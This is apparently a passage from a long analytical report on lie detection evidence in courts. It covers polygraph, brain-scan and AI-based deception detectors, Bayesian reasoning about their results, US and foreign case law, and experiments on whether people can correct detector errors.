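A liar's repeated attempts may not be independent either. If the software reacts to something permanent, such as a flat voice, he will get much the same result each time, and his chance of passing at least once could stay near 26%. Practice could raise that chance. Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and Kremnitzer (2002), in *Trial by Polygraph*, cite experiments in which polygraph examiners misjudged 50% to 70% of people who used tricks such as biting their tongue or counting backwards in sevens. If a prepared liar has a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, he has about an 88% chance of passing at least once in three. Nobody has shown that the same tricks work on face or text software, but a defendant with private access to the software could find out which ones do.

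### Lying is not guilt

Proof that someone lied may be weak evidence of who committed the crime, since an innocent man might lie to hide an affair. English judges have a standard warning for jurors about this, named after *R v Lucas* (1981). According to The Independent's law report of *R v Goodway* (1993), before jurors treat a defendant's lie as support for guilt, they must be satisfied that it was deliberate, that it concerned something that matters to the case, and that there was no innocent motive for it. The judge should remind them that people sometimes lie out of shame or to strengthen a true story. Goodway had admitted lying to the police, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal against a murder conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about what those lies could prove.

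A judge's warning to jurors that honest people sometimes lie can help either side, depending on whose lie it concerns. In *R v Pitcher* (2021), a man convicted of murder complained that the judge had given this warning about a prosecution witness. The warning makes it easier for jurors to go on believing such a witness.

A "deceptive" result is weaker evidence of guilt than of lying, because some innocent suspects lie and some guilty ones tell the truth. Suppose that 90% of guilty suspects lie about where they were on the night of a crime, and that 30% of innocent suspects do too. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The 74.4% detector would flag about 70% of the guilty suspects and 40% of the innocent ones, so a guilty suspect is about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. By Bayes' rule, a juror who was 50% sure of guilt before the result should become 63% sure, but one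 who confused lying with guilt would become 74% sure.

Whether a defendant is lying and whether he is guilty are most nearly the same question when he says "I didn't do it". Even then, a juror would have to be about 77% sure of guilt beforehand for a "deceptive" result with a likelihood ratio of 2.9 to raise that to 91%, the threshold for conviction that follows from Blackstone's ratio. The question put to the defendant also has to be about facts. The Regulator's guidance allows an expert to give evidence that one person struck another, but not that the blow was a criminal assault, because assault is a legal concept. A man who honestly believes that he acted in self-defence can deny murder without lying and may still be legally guilty.

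Tests of recognition have the same gap, although their results can be much stronger evidence. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues describe a review of ten mock-crime experiments in which the concealed information test correctly classified 84% of 248 guilty people and 94% of 208 innocent ones. Guilty people were therefore 14 times as likely to fail as innocent people, a likelihood ratio of 14. But the test detects knowledge of the crime, not guilt, so a suspect who fails has, as Ben-Shakhar and colleagues put it, "something to account for".

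### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying by the likelihood ratio is correct only if the result adds information the juror has not already used. Suppose a juror starts at 50%, notices the witness's long pauses, and moves to 60%. The screen then shows "deceptive", and multiplying by 2.9 takes the juror to 81%. If the software based its label on those same pauses, the juror has counted them twice.

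The right answer depends on whether the juror or the software reads the pauses better. If the juror's reading was sound, the label adds nothing and 60% is correct. If the software's reading is more reliable, the juror should set the first impression aside, go back to 50% and apply the ratio once, which gives 74%. Neither method gives 81%, and a juror can't use either one without knowing which cues produced the label.

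Agreement between two detectors can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a face program and a voice program each have a likelihood ratio of 2.9 and both flag the witness, multiplying the ratios gives 8.4, which raises a 50% probability that she is lying to 89%. But both programs may be reacting to her fear, in which case their results are not independent. The Regulator's guidance warns that experts who wrongly treat related findings as independent risk "double-counting" and overstating the evidence.

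The repetition can also begin before the trial. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues use "contamination" for cases where polygraph examiners read into the chart what they already believe about the suspect. If an examiner has seen the eyewitness statement and it influences the test, the jury hears the eyewitness and the test result as two pieces of evidence, though the second partly repeats the first. The result may even reflect information that the judge has excluded. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues recommend using an examiner who doesn't know the facts of the case, which works for recognition tests but is hardly practical for the usual polygraph test.

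Automated scoring does not show how much the score adds to what a court would know without it. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people's judgments of the same testimony with and without the score, and check both against the truth. The National Research Council found "essentially no evidence" on whether polygraph testing adds predictive value to other methods.

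## Why have courts kept lie detectors out, and is that justified when people detect lies so badly?

American judges have excluded lie detector results for about a century, usually because they doubt that the test works or because they hold that deciding who is honest is the jury's job. Better software might one day remove the doubt about accuracy, but it would strengthen the objection about the jury, since jurors would have more reason to defer to a machine that was nearly always right.

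### From general acceptance to known error rates

In the early 1920s James Alphonso Frye stood trial for murder in Washington. His lawyers wanted William Marston to testify about a test that used blood pressure to detect deception. The trial judge refused, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder. In 1923 an appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance" in its field before a court admits it. *You Can't Handle the Truth* (Shniderman, 2012) describes this ruling as the first legal opinion on lie detection evidence.

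The Frye test leaves open which field must accept a method. Polygraph examiners accept the polygraph, while many academic psychologists do not. An automated lie detector would raise the same problem, because the computer scientists who build it, the psychologists who study lying and the police who buy it could all claim to be the relevant field.

In 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. According to *Admitting Doubt* (2010), a Harvard Law Review article, Daubert gave judges the decision on admitting scientific evidence, which Frye had essentially outsourced to scientists. Under Daubert, a judge may consider whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate and the standards controlling its use, and whether the field accepts it. Most states have since adopted Daubert,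 but a significant minority still use Frye, according to *Fred Schauer* (2026), by the federal judge Rakoff.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the Daubert approach. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 made clear that the party offering the expert must show the judge that these conditions are more likely than not met, a question some judges had been leaving to the jury. The amendment also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method, so an expert could not testify that someone is lying on the basis of a likelihood ratio of 2.9.

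The judge must find it more likely than not that the method is reliable enough for its purpose. A test does not qualify merely because it gives the right answer more often than not, and one that is right 55% of the time would be a poor candidate even if everyone agreed on that figure. Rule 702 covers only expert witnesses, a gap that the draft federal Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence is meant to close.

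Even if evidence satisfies Rule 702, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude it when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. All good evidence hurts one side, so the prejudice has to be unfair, for instance because jurors are likely to give the evidence far more weight than it deserves.

### Eight justices for the ban, four for the jury argument

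Edward Scheffer was an airman in California who worked as an informant on Air Force drug investigations. In April 1992 his supervisors asked him for a urine sample. Before the result came back, an Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph test. The examiner saw no sign of deception when Scheffer denied using drugs since joining the service, but his urine contained methamphetamine.

At his court-martial, Scheffer said that he had not knowingly taken the drug. The prosecutor attacked his honesty, and Scheffer wanted to respond with the polygraph result. Military Rule of Evidence 707, which is unrelated to the draft federal rule of the same number, bans such results and any mention that someone took, offered to take or failed to take a test. The court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to 30 months' confinement. A military appeals court then ruled, by three votes to two, that a total ban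 violated his right to present a defence.

The Supreme Court restored the conviction in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Justice Clarence Thomas gave three reasons for the ban. Scientists disagreed about the polygraph's accuracy, with estimates ranging from about 87% in laboratory studies to about 50% in the field. Polygraph evidence could weaken the jury's role, because an examiner tells jurors nothing about the events and only adds another opinion on whether the witness is honest. Each test would also lead to a side trial about the examiner's skill and the choice of questions. Thomas added that the ban had not stopped Scheffer from giving his own account of the events.

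Eight justices voted to uphold the ban, but only William Rehnquist, Antonin Scalia and David Souter joined the parts of Thomas's opinion about the jury's role and side trials. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, upheld the ban solely because experts and courts still disagreed in good faith about reliability. Kennedy called the objection to experts deciding the ultimate issue a "tired argument" and doubted that a total ban was wise. Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, also rejected the argument about the jury, so five of the nine justices opposed it.

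Later courts have relied on Thomas's remarks anyway, and Shniderman complains that judges have misapplied them to justify excluding lie detection. The appeals court that considered brain scans in 2012 quoted his warning about the polygraph's "aura of infallibility" without mentioning that most of the justices had declined to join that passage.

Stevens's dissent shows how selective courts are about the evidence they admit. He noted that the Defense Department had run more than 400,000 polygraph tests between 1981 and 1997 and relied on them for many official decisions. Thomas replied that screening staff has less severe consequences than convicting someone. Stevens also cited a 1978 experiment with 20 staged crimes, each with four possible culprits. The polygraph examiner identified the right person in 90% of them, a handwriting expert in 85%, an eyewitness in 35% and a fingerprint expert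 in 20%, with no conclusion in the rest.

Twenty staged crimes are weak evidence of how accurate the polygraph is in real ones. But courts routinely admit eyewitness testimony, which is known for its mistakes, so the polygraph's errors cannot be their only reason for excluding it. Stevens also mentioned a 1983 ruling that let psychiatrists predict in death penalty cases whether a defendant would be dangerous, even if most such predictions were wrong.

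### Three brain scans and an unknown error rate

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that arranged psychiatric care for nursing home patients in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of billing public health insurance for more expensive services than the psychiatrists had reported. He said he had acted in good faith. In late 2009 his lawyer approached Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold lie detection by brain scan, and who agreed to test Semrau and testify for free. Judge Jane Stranch recounts what happened next in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012).

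Laken's method uses fMRI to compare brain activity across different kinds of question. Starting early in the morning on 30 December, he scanned Semrau twice, for about 16 minutes each time. A display showed Semrau the questions in random order and told him to answer each important one with a truth or a lie. Laken concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive" about inflating the billing codes but was "being deceptive" about separate charges for a test of involuntary movements. Semrau had complained of fatigue, so Laken shortened the questions about the movement test and scanned him again on the evening of 12 January. This time the result was "not deceptive".

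Laken had reported accuracies of 86% to 97% from laboratory studies in which volunteers did things like "stealing" a ring. Under cross-examination he conceded that accuracy was only 71% in a 2009 study of a staged sabotage. He also testified that the method had "a huge false positive problem" and that 60% to 70% of honest people failed.

Laken used that problem to explain away the failed scan, but his figures are inconsistent. He testified that in one study the scan had recognised only 6% of honest people as honest. His report on Semrau gave the same figure as the chance that a failed test is correct. The statistician Peter Imrey told the court that this claim was mathematically wrong. If 65% of honest people fail and every liar does too, a failed test has a 6% chance of being correct only when about one examinee in 25 is lying. Nothing suggests that the share was this low among people charged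 with fraud.

The trial judge excluded the scans and the appeals court agreed. The main problem under Rule 702 was that nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory. The volunteers were 18 to 50 years old and faced no prison sentence, while Semrau was 63 and was asked about events from years earlier. Stranch doubted that anyone could ever measure the rate, because in a case like this only the defendant knows whether he is lying. Laken's studies had not used third scans to settle a disagreement between the first two, and the court saw that his explanation for the failed scan would justify retesting anyone until they passed.

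Rule 403 was a separate ground for exclusion. The prosecutors had not known about the lie detector tests, so Semrau had risked nothing by taking them. Laken also admitted that a "not deceptive" result covered the answers as a whole, and that Semrau could have lied on some of the most important questions. The jury convicted Semrau of three counts, all about billing codes, a subject on which he had passed the lie detector test at the first attempt. It acquitted him of every charge about the movement test, a subject on which he had failed the lie detector test and then passed.

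For-Sci-Law's *More on Semrau* (2012) criticises parts of the court's reasoning. The court counted the theory's testability in the scans' favour, although many false theories are testable too. It also confused whether laboratory studies are realistic with whether examiners follow a fixed procedure. Laboratory results can be enough for fingerprint comparison, because a fingerprint looks the same whether a burglar or a volunteer leaves it. But brain activity may well change when the speaker faces prison, and without an accepted theory of how lying affects the brain, nobody can say by how much. For that reason, *More on Semrau* finds the outcome hard to dispute.

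The same reasoning applies to software that scores faces, voices or words, whose accuracy has already dropped in tests on unfamiliar material.

Two other courts considered brain scans at about the same time. A Maryland judge refused to admit a scan that might have helped a murder defendant, Gary Smith, because scientists had not generally accepted the method (MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, *fMRI and Lie Detection*). In New York, Cynette Wilson claimed that an employment agency had stopped giving her work because she reported sexual harassment. Cephos tested her main witness, and Laken was ready to say that the man was very probably truthful. The judge excluded the test because credibility was solely for the jury to decide, and mentioned scientific acceptance only briefly (Meixner 2012, *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier?*).

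Meixner agrees that the scans were not ready for court. He objects to the New York reasoning because it would exclude even a reliable test, and because ordinary people judge honesty poorly. If courts instead exclude a test because it is unreliable, its makers know what they have to prove.

### Places that let some results in

New Mexico is the main exception in the United States. Its courts can admit polygraph evidence even when one side objects, and in 2004 the state's Supreme Court refused to abandon that rule. A party that wants to use a test must list any earlier polygraph tests the person took on the same matter. If Semrau's scans had been polygraphs, his lawyers could not have presented the third without listing the second. Some federal appeals courts leave the decision to the trial judge, while others have kept a total ban.

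According to Leonetti's *Abracadabra, Hocus Pocus, Same Song, Different Chorus*, many other American courts ban polygraph results outright or accept them only if both sides agree. An agreement made before the test stops either side from hiding a bad result. It does not make the test more accurate, and the people most willing to sign may be innocent defendants who trust the test to clear them. If the false positive rate is 20%, 20 of every 100 innocent defendants who sign will fail, and the prosecutor can show the jury those results.

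Japanese police use the concealed information test thousands of times a year. In 1968 Japan's Supreme Court accepted polygraph reports as evidence in a case where the defence had consented. Because the test looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of the crime, Meixner argues that courts should not exclude it even where judges reserve credibility for the jury. An expert who says that a suspect recognised the murder weapon is testifying about what the suspect knows, and jurors still decide whether the suspect is honest.

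Canada's Supreme Court took the opposite view of credibility evidence in *R v Béland* (1987). Two men accused of conspiring to commit robbery testified and then asked to take polygraph tests and present the results. The majority refused, mostly because of long-standing rules of evidence that, as in New York, would have excluded even a more accurate machine. Under those rules, a party may not call one witness merely to vouch for another's honesty, and jurors can judge credibility without an expert.

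The Supreme Court of India held in *Selvi v State of Karnataka* (2010) that police may not force anyone to undergo a polygraph, a brain-activity test, or questioning under a "truth serum", because this violates personal liberty and the right against self-incrimination. Even the results of a voluntary test are not evidence by themselves, although a court may consider what the police find by following them up.

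Suspects can prevent a polygraph test by withholding consent, because the test needs their cooperation. Software can score a recorded interview without the speaker knowing. If the law forbids only forced tests, a court will have to decide whether secretly scoring someone's face counts as forcing them to testify.

Eye trackers are the newest tests to reach American judges. The New Mexico trial judge who let jurors hear John Rael's EyeDetect result set no binding precedent. Leonetti argues that eye trackers share the polygraph's basic weakness, because inferences from volunteers' average responses can be wrong for anyone whose eyes behave unusually. The developers claim success rates of up to 85%, but Leonetti says people chose the cut-offs by judgement and nobody had tested whether examinees could beat the method. The leading rulings concern polygraphs and brain scans, so a judge deciding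 whether to admit software that analyses faces or transcripts would have to reason from those rulings.

### The case for weak evidence

Frederick Schauer, a law professor at the University of Virginia, made the strongest challenge to excluding lie detection evidence. His 2010 article *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* compares brain scans with what courts already use to judge honesty. Jurors watch whether a witness fidgets or looks away, although research shows these signs are unreliable and sometimes misleading. Flawed science, he wrote, may be no worse than "the nonscience that lurks in the heads of judges and jurors". Rakoff, who worked with Schauer on a research project about neuroscience and law, stresses that Schauer meant developing experimental science, not junk, and wanted lawyers to attack it vigorously in court.

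Philosophical Disquisitions' *Schauer on (fMRI) Lie Detection in the Law (Part Two)* (2012) identifies two arguments in a related article by Schauer. One, about progress, is that a court should welcome a method that makes its judgements more accurate, even a poor method, if it replaces a worse one. Neither the oath nor cross-examination has a known accuracy rate, and cross-examination may not expose a practised liar.

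The other strand is that courts and scientists use evidence for different purposes. Scientists set a high bar for accepting a finding because a false one harms science. Courts have different errors to worry about, and how much harm those errors do depends on who offers the evidence and what it is meant to prove. In a lecture summarised in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer*, Schauer said that a brain scan with 60% accuracy would be much too weak to convict anyone but enough to create reasonable doubt.

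The principle is sound, but the example overstates what such a scan can do. If the scan correctly classifies 60% of liars and 60% of honest people, a "truthful" result is 1.5 times as likely from an honest defendant as from a lying one (0.6 ÷ 0.4). A juror who was 95% sure of guilt should then be about 93% sure, and one who was 99% sure should still be above 98%. The result does not mean that the defendant has a 60% chance of being innocent, and it matters only to jurors who were already close to acquitting.

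The argument that lie detectors would be progress compares them with unaided people, who tell lies from truth correctly about 54% of the time. That figure comes from experiments in which people judged strangers with almost nothing else to go on. Jurors can also consider documents, other witnesses and whether there was a motive. The relevant question is whether jurors decide better with a lie detector's score than without one.

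Schauer answered the complaint about laboratory studies by pointing to eyewitness research, which began with students in low-stakes experiments and produced findings that have mostly held up in more realistic conditions. The evidence so far suggests that results for automated detectors hold up less well. Text software averages 74.4% accuracy across all studies but an estimated 62% in offline ones. A court could accept Schauer's argument in full and still reasonably exclude such detectors.

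### What a weak test does to a trial

A weak test helps only if jurors treat it as weak. A "deceptive" label with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise a juror's belief that a witness is lying from 50% to only 60%. But if an expert has told the jury that the machine is right 95% of the time, as polygraph examiners have claimed in court, the juror will raise it to 95%. Thomas thought that a machine's scientific appearance could lead jurors to give up their own judgement, whereas Stevens trusted them to follow a judge's instructions. Experiments with jurors can test who is right.

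Schauer relied on cross-examination to keep weak science in check. Rakoff gives an example of how this can work. A homeowner sues a pipe manufacturer after a flood, and the plumber testifies that pipes burst for only three reasons. He says he installed and insulated these pipes properly, so the manufacturer must be to blame. Nobody has tested the plumber's theory in a laboratory, but Rakoff thinks most judges would let him testify, and the manufacturer's lawyer can ask him whether there is a fourth reason.

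Lawyers cannot cross-examine software. The Nebraska Supreme Court raised a similar objection to the polygraph in 1949, when it said that lawyers could question the examiner about training and procedure but could not cross-examine the machine. Courts accept other machines, such as breath-alcohol testers, but a technician can check those against a sample with a known amount of alcohol. A lie detector can't be checked this way because nobody has a known lie told by the same witness in the same courtroom. A developer could testify about the software's average error rates but might not be able to explain why it flagged a particular answer. The witness couldn't explain it either, because people don't know what their pupils or voices were doing.

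Kotsoglou and Biedermann would not accept Schauer's assumption that the science is imperfect but better than nothing, at least for the polygraph. They regard polygraph-based lie detection as pseudo-scientific and conclude that adding machine learning to it combines ambiguous labels with improvised models. They think criminal justice researchers have heavier legal and ethical duties, because people's basic rights are at stake, and should resolve these problems before claiming to have improved the method. A system trained on staged crimes avoids the problem with labels, but it still depends on the theory that honest and lying people react differently to an accusation.

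Schauer's argument would also help defendants, who offered most of the lie detector evidence that courts have excluded, from Frye to Semrau. Shniderman finds that the reasons for excluding lie detection apply equally well to fingerprint, bite mark and handwriting evidence, which prosecutors regularly use. In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger (2000) feared that courts would screen experts strictly in civil cases but not in criminal ones, so that the law would protect companies' money better than defendants' liberty. He also found that criminal defendants usually lost when prosecutors challenged their experts.

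This history suggests a double standard, though defendants offer so much of the evidence partly because they choose which results to present. Courts could correct a double standard by raising the bar for bite marks rather than lowering it for lie detectors. Leonetti notes that criminal courts have been quick to accept forensic techniques before anyone had properly validated them, and that wrongful convictions followed. If judges also tend to be more lenient towards the prosecution's experts, a relaxed rule for lie detectors might admit more "deceptive" results against defendants than "truthful" results for them.

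### Admitting only results that help the accused

A court could avoid that danger by admitting lie detector results only when they favour the defendant. Schauer's point about reasonable doubt supports this rule, as does the principle that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Stevens added that honest people fail polygraphs more often than liars pass them, so a pass should be more reliable than a fail. If 20% of honest people fail and 10% of liars pass, a pass is eight times as likely from an honest person as from a liar (0.8 ÷ 0.1), while a fail is only 4.5 times as likely from a liar as from an honest person (0.9 ÷ 0.2).

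Thomas saw no principled way to restrict a constitutional right so that it covered only results that help the accused. A legislature could adopt that restriction as a policy without needing such a justification.

We can roughly estimate whether the rule would do more good than harm. Suppose juries would convict 100 defendants, five of them innocent, and that passing the test always leads to an acquittal. Suppose also, following Blackstone, that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The test in the table is assumed to be equally accurate for liars and honest people, and repeated attempts are assumed to be independent.

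| Test | Innocent defendants acquitted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Harm avoided | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 74.4% accurate | 3.7 of 5 | 24 of 95 | 37 | 24 |
| Best of three such tests | 4.9 of 5 | 56 of 95 | 49 | 56 |
| One test, 62% accurate | 3.1 of 5 | 36 of 95 | 31 | 36 |

The rule does more good than harm with a single test at the average accuracy for text software, but more harm than good if defendants can take three tests in private or if accuracy falls to the estimate for offline studies. Under Laudan's estimate that a wrongful conviction is only about 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it does more harm than good in all three cases. Real juries would not acquit everyone who passed, and would mostly acquit those against whom the other evidence was thin. Innocent defendants are probably more common in that group, which would make the rule look better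 than it does in the table.

The rule would also affect complainants. In a rape trial that depends on one person's word against another's, an expert who says the defendant is truthful is in effect saying the complainant is not. And once passing results became common, a ban like the military rule's on mentioning refusals would not stop jurors from wondering about defendants who presented none.

A court could guard against private retesting by allowing only one test, which the defendant must register in advance and take with an examiner both sides accept. Scheffer's polygraph came close to this, since the government's own examiner ran it. Under these rules a pass would be some evidence of truthfulness, but the prosecutor would also know about every failure when bargaining over a plea. With a 20% false positive rate, one in five innocent defendants who took the test would fail.

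## Can judges and jurors correct the machine's errors?

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that people can correct a lie detector's errors. People often depart from a detector's label, but they are bad at picking out the labels that are wrong. If a court admits a detector's score, the last protection against a false positive is a judge or juror who sees that the label is wrong about an honest witness and disregards it. Lawmakers count on people to make such corrections, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for many systems it classes as high-risk.

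### Overruling right and wrong labels alike

For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 short statements about people's plans for the coming week. Some writers described a real plan, and others pretended a stranger's plan was their own. The researchers trained software on 80% of the statements, and it was 69% accurate on the rest.

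Another 586 people then read the test statements and rated each one on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), earning a bonus for each correct answer. The slider started at 50 for one group and at the software's score for the other two. One of those two groups could move it anywhere, and the other could move it only up to ten points either way.

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with statements about weekend plans. Each of 2,040 people judged one statement, knowing that half the statements were lies. A correct answer earned them 50 pence, and an accusation could cost the statement's writer a bonus. A quarter of the participants had no software, a quarter always saw its label, and a quarter could buy the label for 5 pence. The remaining quarter could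 ask to buy it but never received it. The paper doesn't report false positive rates for these groups, but they can be calculated from the number of accusations and the share that were correct.

| Statements | Who decides | Honest statements called lies | Lies caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week's plans | Software alone | 40% | 76% | 69% |
| Week's plans | People alone | 22% | 24% | 50% |
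| Week's plans | People free to overrule the software | 24% | 25% | 51% |
| Week's plans | People who could move its score ten points | 26% | 60% | 67% |
| Weekend plans | Software alone | 47% | 81% | 67% |
| Weekend plans | People alone | 23% | 16% | 46% |
| Weekend plans | People who always saw the label | 24% | 37% | 56% |
| Weekend plans | People who could buy the label | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, people who were free to overrule the software cut its false positive rate from 40% to 24%. But they did so by disbelieving accusations in general, and they ended up no better than people who had no software. They overturned 53% of its correct labels (114 of 215) and 54% of its wrong ones (51 of 95), so they did about as well as if they had tossed a coin over each label.

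The people who could move the score by only ten points protected honest writers almost as well and still caught 60% of the lies. Raising the software's cut-off would probably have had much the same effect without them. The ten-point limit preserved accuracy by removing most of the human's authority, but oversight is supposed to let a person disregard the machine.

People who could freely overrule the software did not do better than it did, even when it was unsure. Kleinberg and Verschuere checked the 101 statements with scores between 45 and 55. The software was right about 56% of them, and the people were right about 49%.

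### Who follows an accusation

People are usually reluctant to call someone a liar. In a study by von Schenk and colleagues, participants without software accused only 19% of writers, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. Participants who always saw the software's label accused 30%. Most of the extra accusations were correct, since correct accusations rose from 40 to 94 and false ones from 58 to 61.

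When the software's verdict was "truth", 87% of these participants agreed, but when it was "lie", only 40% did. Their reluctance to accept accusations explains why so few honest writers were falsely accused. However, they did not pick out the software's better accusations, since their own were right 61% of the time and the software's were right 63% of the time.

Just under a third of the people who could buy the label did so, and they followed 85% of the "lie" labels they received. If they followed right and wrong labels equally often, an honest writer judged by a buyer had about a 43% chance of being called a liar, compared with 23% when nobody had the software. Among everyone offered the label, including those who declined it, false accusations rose from 58 to 79 out of 255 honest statements.

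Participants who asked to buy a label from the software don't seem to have been especially suspicious. Those who asked but never got one accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who didn't ask, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were more likely to ask if they believed that the software was better at detecting lies than the average person, or than they were, and that it seldom accused people falsely.

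This matters for courts because a judge who privately runs testimony through a detector has chosen to consult it, as has a police officer or a lawyer who uses one to prepare deposition questions. Jurors would usually receive a score whether or not they wanted one. If the same pattern holds, letting people decide for themselves whether to use a detector would mean that its scores mainly reach those least likely to question them.

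### Does it help to know how good the detector is?

Neither experiment gave participants an accuracy figure. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) gave its participants one, along with a measure of the software's confidence in its judgment of each statement. The 373 participants read ten accounts of surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines, each with a note on why the writer might have lied. The researchers invented the software, told half of the participants that it was 54% accurate and the other half that it was 89% accurate, and made its answers correct about that often.

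On a 100-point scale, participants moved an average of 19 points away from the software's accusations, towards "truthful", but only 5 points away from its "truthful" labels. The more certain an accusation was, the further they moved from it.

Part of the pattern, however, would appear even if people ignored the software. Someone who always answered near the middle of the scale, leaning slightly towards "truthful", would be far from a very certain accusation, closer to a hesitant one, and not very far from any "truthful" label. The results look a lot like this, so they may show people partly ignoring the score instead of reacting against its confidence.

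On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, software with 89% accuracy scored 0.90 at separating lies from truths, but people using it scored only 0.76. People using a version with 54% accuracy scored 0.57, which was not reliably different from the software's own 0.54. People therefore lost much of the benefit of the accurate software and did not reliably improve on the weaker version. Even those who knew the software was 89% accurate rated themselves, on average, slightly better than it.

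An accuracy of 89% is also well above the 74.4% that Loconte and colleagues' 2026 review found for text detectors. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and their accusations affected no one, so people with more to lose might behave differently.

### Mock jurors and brain scans

Experiments with mock jurors can show whether lie detection evidence changes verdicts, but not whether it makes them more accurate, because the researchers invent the trial and nobody is really lying.

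*Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* (Jarrett, 2011) describes the best-known of these experiments, by David McCabe and two colleagues. They gave 330 students at Colorado State University a two-page account of a trial in which a man was accused of murdering his estranged wife and her lover. In some versions, an expert testified that the defendant's denials had produced signs of lying on a brain scan, a polygraph or a thermal camera that measures the temperature of the face. Of the students who read about a brain scan, 76% considered him guilty, compared with 47% to 53% of those who read about another machine or no lie detection.

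The experts in these versions offered little reason to trust a scan more than a polygraph. Smethurst, Wilson and Collins (2015) reused the case in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making*, which prints both testimonies. The two are nearly identical apart from the name of the machine and what it measures, so the extra guilty votes probably reflect the prestige of brain science. However, McCabe and colleagues cautioned that whether such an influence counts as unfair prejudice is a complex question.

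Smethurst and colleagues got the opposite result. They recruited 32 students, who gave individual verdicts and then discussed the case in groups of two to six. After discussion, 17% of those with the brain scan voted guilty, compared with 73% of those with the polygraph and 22% of those with neither. Judging from the percentages, however, the three conditions had only 12, 11 and 9 students. The researchers also counted every member of a group separately, although each group had to reach one verdict, so one group changing its mind could have altered the result. Before discussion, the differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The researchers call the study a pilot, and it is only weak evidence against the larger one.

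Brain images seem to influence verdicts less than people once feared. *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) reports four experiments on evidence that a disorder had reduced a defendant's control over his actions. Adding brain images to an expert's spoken testimony about neuroscience made no difference to verdicts. If the scan evidence swayed McCabe's students, a verbal description of it may have been enough.

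None of these mock trials included a score from an automated lie detector. *Hypothetical Courtroom* varies whether an expert witness used AI, but its case concerns a psychopathic defendant, not a witness's honesty.

### Why people reject good advice and follow bad accusations

Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants ignored most of the useful information their software gave them, while the people who bought the score in von Schenk and colleagues' study accused nearly everyone it flagged. Whether a person wanted the score explains part of the difference, but reluctance to accuse someone probably explains more. Calling a stranger a liar about a weekend trip feels rude, and nobody else is making the accusation. In a criminal trial, the police and the prosecutor have already accused the defendant, so a juror who follows a "deceptive" label is only agreeing with them. If that is right, the reluctance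 that protected honest writers in the experiments would protect honest defendants less.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, compared how well software and people could predict the choices of contestants in clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show. Two contestants each secretly choose to split a prize, worth over £13,000 on average, or to steal all of it. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% steal. Software that analysed faces, voices and words, along with facts such as the contestant's age, predicted 65.6% of choices correctly. People predicted 53.5% correctly.

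In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips and estimated how likely each contestant was to steal. In two of the three groups, four of the clips were flagged with the software's prediction that the contestant was very likely to steal or very likely to split. Three of every four predictions were correct.

| When the flag appeared | Estimated chance of stealing, clips flagged "very likely to split" | Estimated chance of stealing, clips flagged "very likely to steal" |
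|---|---|---|
| Never (same clips, no flag) | 37% | 44% |
| After the clip | 36% | 53% |
| Before the clip | 27% | 65% |

Participants who saw a flag first could watch the clip looking for signs that it was right. Those who saw it afterwards compared it with an opinion they already had, and 40% of them said they had relied on their own judgement alone. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think timing can explain why earlier studies of computer advice disagree. In one legal experiment they list, people saw the advice before deciding, and 79% agreed with an expert system whose opinion was wrong. They count Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment as one where advice came afterwards, but the slider with the software's score was below the statement on the same screen, so some participants may have looked at it first.

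People gave more weight to a score because they had asked for it, because it came early or because it came from an impressive machine. None of these reasons has anything to do with whether a particular label is right, so human review is not in itself a safeguard. Depending on the setting, the same person may reject a correct label or accept a false one.

People can correct a machine when they know something it doesn't. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the network doesn't reach. A person may notice the mistake, but software that counts words won't. Their participants rarely had such knowledge, because they were reading about strangers' private plans. Jurors are better placed because they have heard the other witnesses and seen the documents. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that supports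 this, in which combining people with AI tended to help where people already did better than the AI and to do harm where the AI did better. A juror therefore has a good reason to doubt the label if a receipt puts the witness at home, but not if the witness merely looks honest, because people judge honesty from appearance barely better than chance.

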